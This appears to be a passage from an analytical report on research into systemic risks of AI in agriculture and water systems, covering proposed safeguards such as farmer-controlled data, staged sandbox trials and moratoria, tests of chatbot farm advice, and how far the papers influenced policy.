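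The evidence so far suggests that they were right not to. The highest estimate of losses from the solar storm is about 11 million tonnes of maize, roughly 1% of the world's annual maize harvest. Wescombe and colleagues define a catastrophic food failure as a loss of at least 5% of the global supply of all food for several years. To reach that threshold, an AI failure would have to affect several major exporting regions and either persist or do lasting damage, for example to soil.

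Tzachor and his co-authors rightly treated the exclusion of small farmers as an injustice, but that exclusion also limits how far a fault could spread. Hundreds of millions of farms are currently outside the shared platforms and would not fail with them. Bringing these farms in through the same few products would reduce exclusion but increase the risk of a wide failure, so it matters whether small farmers can choose among independent systems. Adoption could also make fields more alike. Galaz and colleagues argued that automation pays best on large farms and so encourages larger, simpler agricultural landscapes, which recover less well from a drought or a new pest.

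### Had nobody asked before?

Tzachor overstated the case when he told the University of Cambridge, as the 2022 paper came out, that "no-one seems to have asked" whether rapid deployment of agricultural AI carried any risks. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, by Galaz and colleagues, had appeared in its final version five months earlier, on 17 September 2021. It covered farming, forestry and fishing, and identified four systemic risks: biased algorithms, unequal access, cascading failures and the trade-off between efficiency and resilience. All four have close counterparts in the 2022 paper. King co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not cite the earlier one among its forty references.

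Those references do include a 2020 study of cyberattacks on smart farms. Seth Baum, another co-author of the Galaz paper, noted in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability* that the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture had already expressed concern about such attacks.

Sparrow and colleagues' article covers hacked tractors, biased data, monocultures and flash crashes. It is dated 2021 but went online on 24 February 2022, one day after Tzachor's. They had submitted it in June 2021, two months before Tzachor's team submitted theirs. The two groups seem to have reached similar conclusions independently, which makes the concerns more credible but weakens the claim to be first. Two of the three researchers in Sparrow's group had also written about the ethics of farm robots in 2021.

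Tzachor had better grounds for saying the subject was neglected. Galaz and colleagues examined 186 sets of principles for responsible AI and found that they mentioned the environment far less than issues such as transparency and bias. The 2022 paper adds mostly agricultural detail, especially the idea that one model's error could cause a regional crop failure if farms grow identical crops and run identical software.

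### From farms to water

Tzachor and Avin next applied the approach to water, working with two engineers. *Rewards, risks and responsible deployment of artificial intelligence in water systems* (Richards, Tzachor, Avin and Fenner, 2023) begins with the need: about a quarter of the world's people lack clean water and about half lack sanitation services. AI could help utilities design and run treatment plants, manage demand and respond to emergencies. But the paper warns that a design error, a malfunction or a cyberattack could compromise a whole system, and that failures could cascade between water, energy, food and other critical infrastructure. It gives these links more prominence than the farm paper does, which stays mostly within agriculture.

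They recommended filling gaps in basic infrastructure and digital skills, establishing institutional and technical safeguards that make AI trustworthy, and choosing which uses to pursue first by assessing benefits and risks together. The last recommendation would help with a weakness of the farm paper, which lists dangers without ranking them. Some of the concern about trust still applies. *Diving into AI*, a perspective on water quality that drew on a workshop in England, found that research was fairly mature in prediction and efficient operation but addressed users' needs much less, including their need for systems they can trust and understand.

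Water utilities in the United States are also fragmented, with about 170,000 separate drinking-water and wastewater systems and no national control room, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America’s sewer systems are surprisingly vulnerable to cyber attacks*. An attacker has traditionally had to break into them one at a time, so this fragmentation has protected the country by accident. If many utilities bought the same AI product, they would lose some of that protection.

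Attackers who use AI could also turn local faults into a wide failure, even if the utilities they target share no systems. The farm paper treated AI as a target of attacks, but by August 2026 hackers were using it against utilities. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported that they had altered water pressure in some towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The disruption was limited. A security specialist told Axios that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, while old problems remain, such as exposed equipment and difficulty installing security fixes. Farms are also exposed to attacks on water systems. NC State Extension's *Water Systems Are Farm Systems* (2026) said that attackers reached two small water installations serving agricultural areas in Israel in 2020, and that shutting down a pump can be enough to create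 an emergency.

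## What safeguards did the authors propose, and did policymakers adopt them?

Tzachor, Devare and colleagues wanted farmers to benefit from AI despite the risks they warned about. Their 2022 paper, *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, proposed better data that farmers control, a wider range of people in the design process, and supervised trials before wide release.

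### Data that farmers control

To address patchy records and farmers' dependence on companies' closed systems, the authors wanted farm data to meet the FAIR standards (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which CGIAR had already adopted. If two institutes record soils and harvests in the same format, a developer can combine their data. Common formats can't supply records that nobody collected, so they would help less with neglected crops and Indigenous practices.

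They also recommended data cooperatives, in which the farmers who supply the data own and control the platform. Members of the Ag Data Coalition in the United States store their records on its platform and decide which agencies or researchers may see them. Another American cooperative, the Grower Information Services Cooperative, pools its members' data and gives them analysis in return.

The authors acknowledge a tension between making farm data open and paying farmers for it. If a company profits from farmers' records, the farmers deserve a share, and payment would encourage them to supply more and better-organised data. But some useful systems make no money, and their developers might not be able to afford the data. The authors suggest charging only commercial users, or sharing data only within groups whose members all stand to gain, and leave the choice to the cooperatives. It may be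 hard to separate commercial from non-commercial use, for example when a charity offers free advice using a company's model.

### Design, moratoria and sandboxes

For the design process, the authors adapted responsible research and innovation, an existing approach to governing new technology that has four dimensions. They listed several measures under each, including these:

| Dimension | Proposed measure | Main risk it addresses |
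|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Scenario exercises during design | Soil damage from software that pursues only yield |
| Reflexivity | Rural anthropologists and ethicists inside AI laboratories | Advice that ignores other values and ways of farming |
| Inclusion | Paid group discussions with randomly chosen smallholders who have no internet access | Exclusion of small farmers |
| Responsiveness | Moratoria on high-risk systems, following a risk assessment | Over-fertilisation and soil damage on a large scale |

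The moratorium is the strongest of these, because it would let a public authority stop a system. Neither the 2020 comment on ethics with urgency nor the BMJ paper that followed proposed anything as strong. But the authors did not say which body would decide or how much risk would justify a halt. Their examples of sufficient harm are all ecological, so it is unclear whether a tractor fleet that hackers could easily take over would qualify.

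The last remedy is the digital sandbox, a supervised, low-risk site, partly physical and partly digital, where developers would test farm AI before wide release. The authors compared it to the biosafety rules for research on genetically modified organisms. Developers would report failures, share anonymised data about them and move to wider use in stages. Governments could set aside public farmland for the trials. The paper's European example is Hands Free Hectare at Harper Adams University in England, where researchers test autonomous farm machinery.

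The authors also warned that risk assessment must not stifle innovation in a field as important as food. They suggested that regulators give sandboxes temporary exemptions from rules that would otherwise block a prototype. This is compatible with safety if the exemption covers only the trial site, but would be less safe if a company could use a successful trial to avoid further checks.

### Which remedies would prevent a shared failure?

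Staged release would do the most to prevent many farms from failing at once. Suppose a company plans to give 1,000 farms a new model that overestimates how much nitrogen their crops need. If 50 farms use it for a season first, the fault may damage 50 harvests instead of 1,000. The authors also wanted friendly hackers to attack systems in the sandbox, which could expose a weakness before it reached every customer.

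A sandbox would miss some faults. A trial in an ordinary year could miss one that appears only in a drought or on another kind of soil, and a trial on a few fields can't show what happens when thousands of farms lose the same cloud service. A crop trial also takes a season, while a software company may update its product every few weeks. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a new trial, and the paper does not discuss this.

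Most of the other remedies address fairness or the environment. Group discussions with smallholders would make their needs harder to ignore, and a code of conduct that puts soil health above yield could reduce pollution, but neither would do much about a faulty update. Data standards make it easier for farmers to switch suppliers, which helps keep several systems in use, but they also make it easier for every supplier to train on the same flawed dataset.

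The paper's strongest argument was its warning about single points of failure, but the authors did not propose backup systems, a way to work without the software, or limits on how many farms depend on one supplier. Farmers who had given up their physical row markers needed this kind of fallback after the solar storm of 2024.

### The chatbot test

Small farmers had some protection while they were outside the shared platforms, but chatbots weaken it because a farmer needs only a phone to use one. They are also a better example of a shared component than the software libraries named in the 2022 paper, since many farmers can ask the same model for advice.

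In *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues assessed whether large language models could support agricultural extension, the advisory services that bring research to farmers. Five of the eight authors have CGIAR links, including Devare and King, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The team saw two main uses: putting technical research into plain language and fitting advice to individual farms. They then tested OpenAI's GPT models on questions from Nigerian cassava growers.

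Members of the team described the results differently. Koo, Devare and King, in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, wrote that the advice on weeds was "not technically inaccurate" but not very helpful. It left out the best practices for particular growth stages and recommended materials that farmers might not be able to afford. Reichman University's press release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), said that ChatGPT got the timing of herbicide wrong and that following its advice would damage crops and lead to food crises. ChatGPT also gave ambiguous advice on pesticides for the fall armyworm, a pest of maize.

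Both accounts of the cassava test may describe the same flaw, because a farmer who doesn't know the right growth stage may spray at the wrong time. The prediction of food crises goes well beyond the evidence. Koo and colleagues called the work a "quick experiment", and it examined the chatbot's answers but did not measure harvests. A great many farmers would have to receive the same bad advice and follow it to cause a crisis.

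The team proposed four safeguards:

- experts in both AI and small-scale farming should take part in developing and checking the advice;
- agricultural data and local knowledge should meet the FAIR standards;
- developers should design the service around what farmers need and can afford;
- farmers and advisers should learn what language models cannot do.

In the press release, Tzachor also complained that nobody was overseeing how farmers used these models or was responsible for the consequences of bad advice. The measures on the list do not fully address this.

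### Has farm advice from AI improved?

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. Farmers' use of chatbots has also grown. According to the World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* (2025), a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green has reached almost 400,000 farmers and advisers in six countries, and 70% of farmers in a recent evaluation acted on its recommendations. Another service, Virtual Agronomist, covers more than 200,000 plots in seven African countries and has reportedly raised yields by up to 1.9 times and profits by up to 4.7 times.

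These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the organisations that run the services, and "up to" describes the best result, not the typical one. Farmers can also act on bad advice, so a chatbot's mistakes matter more if 70% of users follow its recommendations than when farmers were only curious about it.

Digital Green's chatbot already has some of the safeguards the 2023 paper recommended. It looks up answers in material that experts have vetted, and it accepts spoken questions in local languages. *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, a case study of the service in four countries, found that it improved access and personalisation but gave farmers few chances to question the advice or add what they knew.

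The complaint that correct advice can be useless also still applies. CGIAR has pointed out that most tests of language models focus on accuracy and similar scores, which cover only part of what makes farm advice work. An answer that recommends a herbicide the farmer cannot afford could score well on such a test.

Keeping human experts involved is hard because there are too few of them. According to the Reichman press release, about 570 million farms need training, and there are only hundreds of thousands of advisers. With 500,000 advisers, each would have more than 1,100 farms, far too many to check every answer. Experts could realistically vet the source material, test the system before release and review a sample of its answers. They can also be wrong. The World Bank reported that Nuru, an app that diagnoses cassava diseases from photographs, was more accurate than extension agents.

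### How far did the papers travel?

Press coverage is the easiest kind of influence to find. The 2020 comment by Tzachor and colleagues led to the MIT Technology Review interview with Whittlestone. The comment scored 73 on Altmetric, a service that tracks online attention to research, placing it in the top 5% of everything tracked. Altmetric classed 55 of the 79 X users who shared the comment as members of the public, and dated its last mention to May 2022. A Cambridge press release, carried by the trade site yumda, and a summary from TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, repeated the 2022 paper's argument without testing it.

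A 2022 paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues cites the work, but Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both, so the citation shows continuity within CSER more than outside influence.

*Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers*, a more independent source, cites the 2023 paper for the need to keep human experts involved and to guard against answers that are confident but wrong. The developers wrote that this work and a study of a deployed farm chatbot directly informed their design. Their model draws on selected local data, and a local organisation keeps editorial control of the content. This is the clearest known case of someone building the team's safeguards into a product, although it is a pilot and not a public policy.

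### The World Bank's citation

The World Bank report, published on 25 November 2025, is the only policy document confirmed to cite any of this work. It cites the 2023 paper but not the 2020 comment or the 2022 paper. A repost of the report appeared on the Global Landscapes Forum website in August 2026 under project number P179477.

The Bank used the 2023 paper to support its claim that language models can simplify science and make advice more personal. It then wrote that generative AI was "poised to overcome these persistent barriers" to good farm advice. It left out the disappointing answers about cassava, so the passage gives no sign that the study found problems. Elsewhere the Bank recommends local validation and human oversight, but it presents them as lessons from a programme that the Gates Foundation funds.

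The citation is not fully independent either. Jawoo Koo of CGIAR, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, peer-reviewed the Bank's report. The report's description of extension services closely follows the article by Koo, Devare and King, which it also cites. The web link in the report's footnote to the 2023 paper even contains a tag from the website where that article appeared. The paper seems to have reached the Bank through its CGIAR authors, and there is no sign that Tzachor or CSER played a part.

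On shared failure, the Bank went further than the 2022 paper by recommending competition rules to stop a few companies from dominating agricultural AI, and technical choices that let buyers switch suppliers. Its reasons were cost, innovation and fairness, but more suppliers would also mean fewer farms depending on each one.

### Similar ideas with other origins

Several official bodies have made recommendations that resemble the 2022 paper's. FAO (2025) recommends that AI systems account for environmental effects as well as short-term productivity. *How to govern AI in agriculture responsibly*, on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for rules that regulators update through ethics reviews, technical evaluations and continuing consultation. These ideas were common in AI ethics before 2022, so the similarity is not evidence that either body took them from Tzachor and his co-authors. CGIAR's support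 for FAIR data is even weaker evidence of influence, because it predates the paper, which two CGIAR employees co-wrote.

Britain's Food Standards Agency commissioned a study from the research institute RAND Europe. In *Use of AI in the UK Food System*, Zakaria, Bradford and colleagues found that discussion of AI's problems centred on jobs and biased algorithms. They suggested that government institutions consider guidelines or codes of conduct for transparency, modelled on an American executive order.

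Governments have adopted sandboxes widely, but they began before Tzachor's team submitted their paper. Britain's financial regulator opened one for new financial products in 2016, and the European Commission included AI sandboxes in its draft AI Act in April 2021, four months before the submission. Under the Act, a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests a system for a limited time before release. This is close to the paper's idea, but it applies to AI in general and does not require testing on a farm.

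The word "sandbox" also covers different arrangements. India's Agricultural Data Exchange, which the government of Telangana developed with the World Economic Forum and the Indian Institute of Science, gives developers a secure place to experiment with farm data. The World Bank uses the term for a chatbot programme in Kenya and India that was testing its products with more than 40,000 people. Tzachor and his co-authors meant a closely monitored site where a failure would do little harm, and a trial of that size is too large to fit that description.

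The AI Act also uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A small fertiliser model that ran on half of Europe's farms could be a systemic risk in the 2022 paper's sense but fall far below the Act's threshold. The Act's use of the term therefore doesn't show that EU lawmakers accepted the argument about farms.

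No government, regulator or international agency is known to have credited the 2020 or 2022 paper for a safeguard it adopted. Hands Free Hectare and the American data cooperatives existed before the authors recommended them, so they aren't examples of adoption.
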